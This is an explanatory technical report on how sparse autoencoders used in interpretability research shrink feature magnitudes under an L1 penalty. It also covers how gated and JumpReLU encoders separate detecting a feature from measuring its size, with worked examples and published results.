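# How gated, JumpReLU and TopK sparse autoencoders separate detecting a feature from measuring its size

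## What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as Korean text. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

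For each snapshot, an SAE selects which directions to include in the sum and calculates how much of each to add. The original design does both in one calculation, and the amounts tend to come out too small. Later designs, including gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, separate the two steps in different ways. They all keep the encoder, the decoder and the trade-off between accuracy and using few directions.

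### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector x in R^n, a list of n numbers, for each token. Researchers collect these vectors from one place in the model, commonly the neurons of an MLP (the feed-forward block inside each layer) or the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output).

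The coordinates of x are often hard to interpret one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, which researchers had proposed before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data. In this explanation, each feature, meaning each property the network represents, has its own direction in R^n, and x is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. R^n has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more than n features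 if some overlap between them does little harm.

For N unit vectors in n dimensions, at least one pair must overlap with a dot product of size √((N − n)/(n(N − 1))) or more. This bound approaches 1/√n when N is much larger than n, which is only 0.02 for n = 2,500. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use the bound to help explain why larger models have lower loss. They note that language models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, before counting any abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. They found strong superposition in all four families of open models they examined.

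When feature directions overlap, the presence of one feature causes small false readings along the others. This interference is tolerable if few features are present at a time and something filters out the small readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case. Two features, a and b, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only the single number h = a − b. The estimate of a is h when h is positive and zero otherwise, and the estimate of b is −h when h is negative and zero otherwise. These estimates are wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Without the cutoff at zero, even the best linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

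Superposition is now in dispute, at least as an account of neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B suggests that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents. These results bear mostly on MLP neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors still expects this kind of compression in the residual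 stream, where many SAEs are applied. An SAE can be useful even if the superposition hypothesis is wrong, provided that its sums are accurate, short and intelligible.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons. Their lists of directions ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries. The notation below mostly follows *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024).

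An SAE has M hidden units, or latents, with M usually much larger than n. Latent i has an encoder row w_i and a bias b_i, which together turn the input into a single number, the pre-activation:

z_i = w_i·x + b_i

An activation function then turns z_i into the latent's output f_i. In the original design this is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

f_i = ReLU(z_i) = max(0, z_i)

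The decoder gives each latent a direction d_i of length 1 and adds up the directions in the amounts the encoder produced:

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and b_dec is a constant vector. (Many published versions subtract b_dec from x before encoding. That only adds a constant to each z_i, so b_i can absorb it.)

The set of latents with non-zero output on a given input is the on/off code, or support. When latent i is on, the size of f_i is its magnitude. A latent is a part of the SAE, while a feature is a property represented in the network under study. Experiments are needed to establish whether a given latent tracks a given feature. The researcher picks M, so it doesn't indicate how many features exist. Shi and colleagues cite a warning in the release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, that 30 million latents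 would not establish 30 million features.

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a large set of activation vectors:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the magnitudes multiplied by a sparsity coefficient λ. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of latents that are on, small. But L0 stays constant under small changes to the weights and then jumps, so its derivative can't guide training. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute because it decreases smoothly as the magnitudes approach zero. The penalty switches some latents off, but it also lowers the magnitudes of latents that should be on, an unwanted side effect called shrinkage.

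The directions d_i need a fixed length because training could otherwise halve the penalty by halving every f_i and doubling every d_i, which would leave the reconstruction and the on/off code unchanged.

Finding the sparsest exact code for a vector, given the list of directions, is NP-hard in general, but well-developed iterative algorithms can approximate it. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these and chose the simpler one-step encoder, because it copes with very large datasets and because they were concerned that a stronger method might extract features the network itself cannot use. The one-step encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which is close to what an MLP layer does. This argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who repeat it, did not test it.

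Training can also leave some latents permanently unused, or "dead", a problem common to ReLU networks. If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, it always outputs zero and the ReLU passes no gradient back to its weights, so nothing brings it back into use. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, count a latent as dead once it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

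### One input, encoded and decoded

An example with two dimensions and three latents shows how a sparse autoencoder works. Shi and colleagues use three unit directions in a plane, 120° apart, so any two have a dot product of −½. By the bound above, this is the smallest overlap that three directions in a plane can have. Here the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, and every bias is zero.

Now take an input that contains the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 1:

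x = 3d_1 + d_2 = (2.5, 0.866)

| Latent | w_i = d_i | Pre-activation z_i | Output f_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.866) | −1.25 + 0.75 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.866) | −1.25 − 0.75 = −2 | 0 |

The decoder returns x̂ = 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0). The difference from x is (0, 0.866), so the squared error is 0.75. With λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.25, and the loss is 1.00. L0 is 1, although the input contained two features.

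Interference between the features caused the error. The second feature contributed +1 to z_2, but the strong first feature contributed 3 × (−½) = −1.5, so latent 2 stayed off. The second feature also lowered z_1 by 0.5. If only the first feature had been present, the pre-activations would have been 3, −1.5 and −1.5, the ReLU would have removed both negative values, and the reconstruction would have been perfect. Shi and colleagues work through that case and add that when all three features are equally strong, the directions cancel to give x = 0, which no decoding method can distinguish from an empty input.

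The decoder could have reconstructed x exactly from the outputs (3, 1, 0), for a loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The outputs (4, 2, 1) also give x exactly, because the three directions sum to zero and adding one unit of each changes nothing. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but the second has a larger L1 penalty, which raises its loss to 0.7. The encoder in the example produces neither code, and most of the problems in the rest of this report come from the encoder.

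### The encoder as a set of flat boundaries

Each latent has one flat boundary, formed by the inputs at which z_i = 0. This boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general. The row w_i is perpendicular to it, and changing the bias b_i moves it towards or away from the origin.

The pre-activation measures distance from the boundary. Let p be the point on the hyperplane nearest to x, and let s be the distance from p to x, counted as positive on the side w_i points to and negative on the other. Then x = p + s w_i/‖w_i‖, where ‖w_i‖ is the length of w_i. Substituting this into the formula for z_i gives

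z_i = (w_i·p + b_i) + s‖w_i‖ = s‖w_i‖

because the bracket is zero for any point on the boundary. In the worked example the rows have length 1 and the boundaries pass through the origin. Latent 1's boundary is the vertical axis, and the input sits 2.5 units to its right. The same input is 0.5 units on the wrong side of latent 2's boundary.

A ReLU latent is therefore on when the input lies on the positive side of its hyperplane, and its magnitude is the distance from that hyperplane multiplied by ‖w_i‖. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe these as two roles of the encoder, detecting which features are active and estimating how strong they are. A ReLU encoder uses one boundary per latent for both roles, so adjusting it for one affects the other. For example, setting b_1 = −0.5 would keep latent 1 off for a weak false reading, but it would also reduce the latent's output on the example input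 from 2.5 to 2.

Tilting the boundary can also cause errors. With w_2 = (0, 1.155), latent 2 would correctly output 1 on the example input, but it would output 0 on x = d_2 + d_3, even though the second feature is also present there at strength 1.

### How researchers score an autoencoder

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers mostly rely on two indirect measures. The first is L0, averaged over many inputs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 to 200 as the usual range, in SAEs with thousands of latents or more.

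The second is loss recovered. Researchers run the language model on ordinary text, replace the activation vector x with the reconstruction x̂ at the chosen place, let the rest of the model carry on from there, and measure how well it still predicts the next token. The measure of prediction is cross-entropy loss (CE), where lower is better. They compare the result with the intact model and with a model in which they have replaced the activation vector with zeros:

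loss recovered = 1 − (CE with x̂ − CE intact) / (CE with zeros − CE intact)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%. For example, if the loss were 3.0 with the original activations, 3.1 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros, the score would be 1 − 0.1/5 = 98%.

Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because the baseline it is compared with, deleting the residual stream, damages the model so badly. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore matter a lot.

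L0 and loss recovered are only informative together, because an SAE can reach a low L0 by leaving out part of its input, or high fidelity by switching on hundreds of latents. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs of the same design with different values of λ and plot loss recovered against L0. This curve is the design's sparsity-fidelity frontier. One design beats another if its curve is higher at every L0, or equivalently if it needs fewer active latents to reach any given fidelity. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how sparse the code needs to be.

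Most claims of progress in SAE design are about this frontier between sparsity and reconstruction, which is only a proxy for how well an SAE helps explain the network. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every input perfectly with only one latent active at a time (an L0 of 1) by giving each possible input its own direction, but we would learn nothing about the network from it. Karvonen and colleagues found a mismatch in practice when they tested more than 200 SAEs. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested portions of its list of directions to reconstruct the input on their own, had a worse frontier than TopK and BatchTopK but scored better on several tests of whether latents pick out separate concepts.

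## Why a ReLU encoder reports magnitudes that are too small

Three separate effects make a ReLU encoder's magnitudes too small. Raising a latent's threshold to exclude noise also lowers its activation whenever the feature is present. The L1 penalty lowers magnitudes directly. Noise in the encoder's input also lowers them, even when training uses no penalty. Discussions of shrinkage often treat these effects as one, but correcting one may not correct the others.

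### One boundary for firing and measuring

A ReLU latent uses the same boundary to detect a feature and to measure it. Let the encoder row have length 1, and let u = w_i·x be the latent's reading before adding the bias. If the bias is −t, the output is

f_i = max(0, u − t)

The latent fires when u is above t, and whenever it fires its output is t less than its reading.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical toy example. A feature is on for half of all inputs. When it is off, interference from other features with overlapping directions gives u a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When it is on, u has mean 2 and variance 1/4. A good latent would output u when the feature is on and zero when it is off.

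The table gives the results for four encoders. The last two columns cover inputs where the feature is on, and a miss counts as an output of zero.

| Fires above | Measures from | Multiplier | Fires when feature is off | Misses when feature is on | Mean output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | under 0.01% | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 16% | 2% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 16% | 2% | 1.8 | 0.19 |
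| 1 | 0 | 1 | 16% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.02 |

With the boundary at 0, the sizes are right, but the latent fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Moving the boundary to 1 removes about two thirds of those false firings but also halves the average output, from 2 to 1.

Multiplying the output by a constant can correct the average but not every individual value, because a straight line that starts from zero at u = 1 can agree with the correct line at only one point. The multiplier with the smallest squared error is about 1.8, which brings the average most of the way back. With that multiplier, a reading of 1.5 becomes 0.9 and a reading of 3 becomes 3.6, and only a reading of 2.25 comes out right. The spread of the outputs, which should be 0.5, grows to about 0.9. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a multiplier of 2, which they say is probably not optimal. It corrects the average but doubles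 the spread.

The last row of the table shows an encoder that fires only above 1 but measures from 0. A ReLU latent can't do this, but the gated encoder and its successors can. The error that remains in this row comes entirely from the 2% of cases the encoder misses. It detects the feature no better than the other encoders with a boundary at 1, and its false positives output the whole reading, which averages 1.5. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses the same argument to motivate giving each latent its own firing threshold.

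Real features are on for far fewer than half of inputs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say this doesn't change the argument much, but it does make the problem worse. If the feature were on for 1% of inputs, a boundary at 0 would produce about 50 false firings for every true one, and a boundary at 1 would still produce about 16. A rare feature therefore needs a higher boundary, which requires a larger subtraction.

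The toy case has other limits, most of which its authors point out. They did not test it on a real model, and they hold the encoder's direction fixed, although an SAE can learn a different one. They also suspect that most features are basically yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is about basketball, and that the size of the activation tracks the model's confidence. If so, accurate sizes matter only when that confidence matters.

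Training also won't move the boundary away from 0 unless firing is penalized. False firings hurt only sparsity, and they slightly improve the reconstruction because the interference is really there in the input. The L1 penalty on a small false firing is very small, so an L1-trained latent may end up with a fairly low boundary and still fire on interference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculate that this is why many latents are clean at high activations and noisy near zero.

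### What the L1 penalty subtracts

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage even when there is no interference. Consider an input with one feature of strength g, and a latent whose decoder direction matches it exactly. If the latent's output is a, the loss is

(g − a)² + λa

Its derivative with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ, which is zero at a = g − λ/2. If g is less than λ/2, the derivative is positive for every a above zero, so the best output is zero. Together,

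a = max(0, g − λ/2)

This rule is called soft thresholding. For g = 1 and λ = 1, the correct output of 1 has a loss of 1, all from the penalty. An output of ½ has a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, for a loss of 0.75. The SAE therefore minimizes its loss here by outputting half the true strength.

The penalty subtracts the same amount at every strength, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5%, a feature of strength 1 loses half, and a feature of strength 0.4 disappears. The feature's frequency makes no difference in this model, because it scales the error and the penalty equally.

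An L0 penalty instead adds a fixed λ to the loss whenever the output a is nonzero. The best output is then either a = g, which gives a loss of λ, or a = 0, which gives a loss of g². The latent should therefore output g when g² is greater than λ, and zero otherwise. This is called hard thresholding. With λ = 1, strengths of 0.4, 0.9 and 3 become 0, 0.4 and 2.5 under the L1 penalty, but 0, 0 and 3 under the L0 penalty.

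Tibshirani and Wasserman derive both rules in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*. (They halve the squared error, so their cutoffs are λ and √(2λ) instead of λ/2 and √λ.) They also explain that the L0 penalty does not shrink magnitudes because it is constant once the on/off code is fixed, so the best magnitudes are those that minimize the squared error.

When several latents are active, the amount each magnitude shrinks depends on how their directions overlap. In the earlier worked example, where the two active directions had a dot product of −½ and λ was 0.1, the exact code (3, 1, 0) had a loss of 0.40. The slightly wrong code (2.9, 0.9, 0) has a loss of 0.39, the lowest possible. Each magnitude shrinks by 0.1, twice the λ/2 it would shrink by if its latent were active alone. In general, the magnitudes of two active latents with dot product c each shrink by λ/(2(1 + c)), which is more than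 λ/2 when the directions partly oppose each other and less when they partly agree. With more latents, a single magnitude can exceed its least-squares value, as Tibshirani and Wasserman note, but the sum of the magnitudes is always smaller.

These are the outputs that minimise the loss. A one-step encoder can only approximate them, but training pulls it in their direction.

### The lasso and refitting after selection

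Statisticians have known about this trade-off for decades. The standard reference is Robert Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). The lasso is a linear regression that limits the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which is equivalent to an L1 penalty. Tibshirani notes that when the predictors are uncorrelated, the lasso moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, while choosing the best subset of predictors leaves the large coefficients unchanged.

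In his example with real prostate cancer data, the lasso and subset selection chose the same three of eight predictors: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. The lasso gave them smaller coefficients than a full regression did, while subset selection tended to give them larger ones.

Tibshirani regarded shrinkage as an advantage. A small change in the data can make subset selection produce a very different model, and accepting a little bias can make predictions more accurate. Tibshirani and Wasserman also warn that avoiding shrinkage can do harm when the signal is weak compared with the noise. The case against shrinkage is stronger for SAEs, because researchers read a latent's magnitude as a measurement of how strongly a feature is present, so bias in the magnitude is itself a problem.

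Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) point out in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that, for a fixed set of decoder directions, an SAE's ideal code for an input is the solution to a lasso problem. They borrow a remedy from the same literature, the adaptive lasso, which gives each coefficient its own penalty. Their version keeps a running average of each latent's output and lowers the penalty on latents with a high average. This should remove most of the shrinkage from latents that are often on. But the average includes inputs on which a latent is off, so a latent that fires strongly but rarely also has a low average, and its penalty goes up.

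A simpler remedy is to use the lasso only for selection. The analyst runs the lasso, then refits the nonzero coefficients by ordinary least squares, with no penalty. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, describes this as undoing the shrinkage of the selected coefficients. *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (2010) proves that the refitted estimates have less bias than the lasso's and converge to the truth at least as fast, even when the lasso has missed some relevant predictors. The best λ for the lasso alone is not necessarily the best for the lasso followed by refitting, so the textbook advises tuning λ for the whole procedure.

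We can use the same idea to test an SAE for shrinkage directly, by fixing which latents are on for each input, re-optimising only their magnitudes, and checking whether they go up. Gao and colleagues proposed this test, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated it on a toy network that squeezes 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. The paper compared an L1-trained SAE with a TopK SAE, which keeps the K largest pre-activations and has no L1 penalty. Both had about 4 latents on per input.

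On 5,000 held-out inputs, refitting raised the L1 SAE's magnitudes by 22.5% on average and removed 91% of its squared error. It lowered the TopK SAE's magnitudes by only 0.05%, which is good evidence that the L1 penalty caused the low magnitudes. Refitting also removed 65% of the TopK SAE's error, because a one-step encoder gets individual magnitudes wrong in both directions and refitting them input by input corrects those errors. Some of the L1 SAE's improvement must therefore have come from correcting such errors and not from reversing shrinkage.

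### Noise in the encoder's input

Regression dilution is an older statistical problem and does not depend on a penalty. Suppose researchers want to know how a patient's long-term blood pressure affects some outcome, but have only one reading per patient. Part of each reading is random variation unrelated to the outcome, so the slope they fit is too shallow. Noise in the outcome would make the slope less certain without biasing it.

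An encoder is in the same position. Its reading is u = g + e, where g is the strength of the feature and e is interference from other features. Assume that the interference averages zero and is unrelated to g, and that other latents take care of reconstructing those other features, so that this latent only has to supply g. Leaving out the ReLU for a moment, the output is mu for some multiplier m, and the average squared error is

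(1 − m)²G + m²N

where G is the average of g² and N is the average of e². The error is smallest at

m = G/(G + N)

This is less than 1 whenever there is any noise. It is also smaller for rarer features, because g is zero on most inputs, which makes G small, while the noise is present on every input. Wright and Sharkey (2024), whose experiments are described below, make the same point by noting that the rarer a feature is, the more likely any given firing of its latent is to be accidental.

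A ReLU removes the negative half of the noise, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. In the toy case, again with the boundary at 0, let the feature's true strength always be 2 when it is on. If it is on for half of inputs, the best multiplier is 0.84, and the average output when the feature is on is about 1.7. If it is on for 5% of inputs, the best multiplier is 0.29 and that average is about 0.6.

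These low outputs minimize the squared error for this encoder. In the 5% case, raising the multiplier to 1 would make the true firings right on average, but it would more than triple the total error, from 0.14 to 0.49, because it would magnify the false firings too. Removing the L1 penalty and refitting the multiplier reverses some of the shrinkage caused by the penalty, but it leaves regression dilution in place. Reducing dilution requires a less noisy reading or a better way to exclude false firings.

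### Repairing trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with raising awareness of shrinkage in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey called it feature suppression, and in early 2024 they tried to fix it in SAEs after training. They used Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. For each layer they trained an L1 SAE with 2,048 latents, of which roughly 13 to 80 were active for a typical token.

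To look for shrinkage, they divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of its input. The average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in every layer except the last, where it was 0.995. Shrinkage would produce ratios below 1, but it isn't the only possible cause. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later pointed out that any imperfect SAE has reconstructions shorter than its inputs on average, even if it has no bias. For example, an unbiased SAE that fails to capture 20% of the squared length of its inputs would have a ratio of about √0.8, or 0.89. They proposed a different measure that allows for this, described in a later section.

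For the repair, Wright and Sharkey added one multiplier per latent between the encoder and the decoder. They trained the multipliers, sometimes along with other parts of the SAE, on reconstruction error alone. Without an L1 penalty to keep the SAE sparse, they had to freeze the rest of it. They measured the reduction in squared error and the effect on the language model's perplexity, the exponential of its cross-entropy loss. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises perplexity, and the second column of results gives the share of that rise each repair removed. The figures are averages over the layers.

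| What the extra training could change | Squared error removed | Perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The original SAE, with its original loss | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multipliers only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Multipliers and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Multipliers, decoder directions and decoder bias | 8.8% | 24.1% |

In the first row, which is a control, more training alone achieved almost nothing. The multipliers account for most of the gain. They can't change which latents are on or what direction each one writes, so in principle they don't make the latents harder to interpret. Retraining the decoder helped further, although the directions barely changed (their average cosine similarity with the originals was 0.983). With the decoder retrained, the length ratios in the first five layers rose to between 0.92 and 0.98.

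Wright and Sharkey also tried retraining parts of the encoder. Every version sharply increased the number of latents that were on, including the one that trained only the encoder's biases and the multipliers. We would expect this from the shared boundary, because with no penalty, the easiest way for training to restore magnitudes is to move each boundary back towards the noise, which makes more latents fire.

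The shared boundary also helps explain why the gains were so modest compared with the 91% in Bal's test. The L1 penalty reduces each activation by a roughly constant amount, so the right correction would add a constant back whenever the latent is on. A ReLU encoder can't do that without moving the boundary. The correction has to be a multiplier instead, and one that is right for a latent's typical activation will overcorrect strong activations and undercorrect weak ones. Bal could choose a new magnitude for every latent on every input. He also used a toy network, while an SAE with 2,048 latents may lack directions for many of the features in a real model.

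Finally, Wright and Sharkey checked the soft-thresholding formula against the corrections that their fine-tuning had learned. The formula predicts that weak latents need larger multipliers than strong ones, and that frequency doesn't matter. In layer 5, the one they analysed in detail, weaker latents did need larger multipliers, with a correlation of −0.71 between the multiplier and the logarithm of the latent's average strength. But the multiplier also had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the latent's frequency, or 0.65 after controlling for strength. The latents that needed the most correction were weak and frequent. Regression dilution does not obviously explain this, since it should affect rare latents most and Wright and Sharkey did not expect their fine-tuning to correct it. The model of one latent in isolation is evidently incomplete.

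Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude from these experiments that fine-tuning can't safely adjust all of an SAE's parameters, because some of them are needed to keep the code sparse and the directions interpretable. Any bias that the L1 penalty has built into those parameters remains after fine-tuning. The researchers therefore changed the encoder so that the penalty would act mainly on detection from the start of training.

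## The gated encoder

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the gated SAE in April 2024. It uses two calculations for each latent instead of one. The first determines whether the latent is on, and the second determines its magnitude. The L1 penalty does not apply to the magnitude.

### Two calculations per latent

Each latent has two encoder rows and two biases. Leaving out the index i, a single latent computes

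π = w_gate·x + b_gate

m = w_mag·x + b_mag

f = 1[π > 0] × ReLU(m)

Here 1[π > 0] is the gate, a step function that equals 1 when π is positive and 0 otherwise. It can switch the latent off but does not otherwise affect the magnitude. The decoder is the same as before.

In the toy case from the previous section, the best encoder fired above a reading of 1 but measured from 0. A gated latent can do this if both rows are the same, b_gate is −1 and b_mag is 0. A reading of 1.5 gives π = 0.5, so the gate opens and the latent outputs the full 1.5. A reading of 0.8 gives π = −0.2, so the output is zero.

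Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the idea from gated linear units, a component of many language models that multiplies one linear map of the input by a squashed version of another. Researchers in sparse coding had also tried using gates to counter shrinkage. *Compressive Sensing and Neural Networks from a Statistical Learning Perspective* (2020) describes networks that imitate a fixed number of steps of a thresholding algorithm. These networks need high thresholds to produce sparse outputs, but high thresholds shrink those outputs, so one variant adds a "gain gate" that enlarges them again. The gated SAE avoids the subtraction that causes the shrinkage.

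A second set of encoder rows would make the SAE about 50% larger. With n = 2,048 and M = 32,768, the encoder and the decoder each have about 67 million weights, and the second set would add another 67 million.

### Tied weights and the equivalent threshold

Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid most of this cost by making the two rows point in the same direction:

w_mag = exp(r_mag) w_gate

Each latent has its own learned r_mag, and the exponential keeps the scale positive. Each latent therefore has one direction, one scale and two biases. This adds 2M parameters to a ReLU SAE, or 65,536 in the example above, about 0.05% of the total.

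With this tying, the gate is equivalent to a threshold on the magnitude calculation. Write ρ for exp(r_mag), and let z be the magnitude pre-activation:

z = ρ w_gate·x + b_mag

The gate is open when w_gate·x + b_gate > 0. Multiplying by ρ, which is positive, gives ρ w_gate·x + ρ b_gate > 0. Since ρ w_gate·x equals z − b_mag, the condition becomes

z > b_mag − ρ b_gate

Calling the right-hand side θ, the latent's output is

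f = ReLU(z) if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The gated encoder is a single linear layer followed by the JumpReLU activation function, whose name comes from a 2019 paper on defending networks against adversarial attacks. Geometrically, each latent has two parallel boundaries, one where the gate opens and one where the magnitude would reach zero.

The next table shows how the two interact when w_gate has length 1, ρ = 2 and b_gate = −1. With these values, the gate opens when the reading u = w_gate·x exceeds 1.

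| b_mag | θ | Magnitude reaches zero at | Latent fires above | Output just above that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | u = −0.25 | u = 1 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 0 | u = 1 | u = 1 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | u = 1.5 | u = 1.5 | 0 |

When θ is positive, the output jumps from 0 to θ as the gate opens. When θ is 0, the gate and the ReLU have the same boundary, so the latent is an ordinary ReLU latent. When θ is negative, the gate has no effect, and the ReLU alone determines where the output becomes positive. In the last row, the gate is open for readings between 1 and 1.5, but the output is zero because the magnitude pre-activation is still negative. The latent is therefore an ordinary ReLU latent with its boundary at 1.5.

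A latent with a negative θ loses the benefit of the design, but this seems to be rare. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) checked for it in a two-sided variant of the gated SAE (described below). They found an open gate with a zero magnitude in at most 0.1% of cases. The median jump was 0.19 to 0.66 times a latent's typical non-zero magnitude, depending on the model and the place they studied.

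Some interpretability methods, such as integrated gradients, can miss the effect of the jump. They estimate how much a latent contributes by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, but the jump changes the output without appearing in any gradient.

### Training the gate

The obvious way to train a gated SAE is to keep the original loss but apply the sparsity penalty only to the gate's output. That output is 0 or 1, so the penalty would measure the number of open gates, which is almost exactly L0.

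But this gives the gate no gradient, for the same reason that L0 can't guide training. The reconstruction error gives b_gate no gradient either, because it depends on b_gate only through the step function. Tying the gate and magnitude weights lets the reconstruction error train the latent's direction through the magnitude calculation, but nothing would train b_gate, which sets the point at which the gate opens.

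Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train with a loss that has three terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ(ReLU(π_1) + … + ReLU(π_M)) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The first term of the loss is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive parts of the gate's pre-activations, which do have a useful gradient. By itself, this penalty would only close gates. The third term, the auxiliary reconstruction, counteracts this by penalizing the error when the decoder rebuilds x from those same positive parts. A gate that stays closed when its feature is present increases that error.

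The auxiliary reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so gradients pass through it to the gate without changing the decoder. With tied weights, the three loss terms train the following parts.

| Term | What it trains |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Decoder, shared direction, r_mag, b_mag |
| L1 penalty | Shared direction, b_gate |
| Auxiliary reconstruction | Shared direction, b_gate |

The second and third terms form the loss of an ordinary ReLU SAE, with ReLU(π) as the encoder's output and a decoder that these terms don't update. A gated SAE therefore trains a ReLU encoder inside itself. That encoder's magnitudes still suffer from shrinkage, but the gated SAE uses the encoder only to determine which features are on and takes their magnitudes from the other calculation.

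The one-feature model from the previous section shows the effect. For a feature of strength g and a latent whose decoder direction matches it, the loss while the gate is open is

(g − m)² + λπ + (g − π)²

The best magnitude is m = g, with no shrinkage. The best gate pre-activation is π = g − λ/2, so the gate opens only if g > λ/2. With λ = 1, features of strength 0.4, 0.9 and 3 produce outputs of 0, 0.9 and 3. The L1-trained ReLU latent produced 0, 0.4 and 2.5. Both latents detect the same features, but the gated latent measures their size correctly.

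A limitation of the gated encoder is that nothing in the loss adjusts the gate's threshold to suit the final reconstruction. The threshold sits wherever an L1-trained encoder would put it. JumpReLU SAEs instead train the threshold directly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains SAEs on Qwen3 models, chose JumpReLU over the gated design because earlier work had found it slightly better on the sparsity-fidelity frontier.

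The auxiliary term increases the compute for each training step by about 50%, because a gated SAE runs its decoder twice per input, while a ReLU SAE runs its encoder and decoder once each. Total training time usually rises by much less, because researchers spend much of it generating activation vectors or reading them from disk. The extra pass is needed only during training. To keep their comparisons fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents.

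The loss does not prevent dead latents, so the original gated SAEs relied on resampling, which periodically reinitialises latents that almost never fire. In their later JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained gated SAEs with a modified loss that made resampling unnecessary.

### Why one direction is enough

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested three changes to the design on MLP activations from a one-layer language model, comparing each variant's sparsity-fidelity frontier with that of the standard gated SAE.

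The first change let the auxiliary reconstruction train the decoder, which made the frontier worse. This supports the reason for freezing the decoder in that reconstruction. The auxiliary reconstruction uses shrunken magnitudes, so training the decoder on it partly fits the decoder to values that the finished SAE never uses.

The second change removed r_mag, so the gate and the magnitude calculation could differ only in their biases. Performance fell only slightly, as we would expect if the L1 penalty mostly subtracts a constant that a separate bias can restore.

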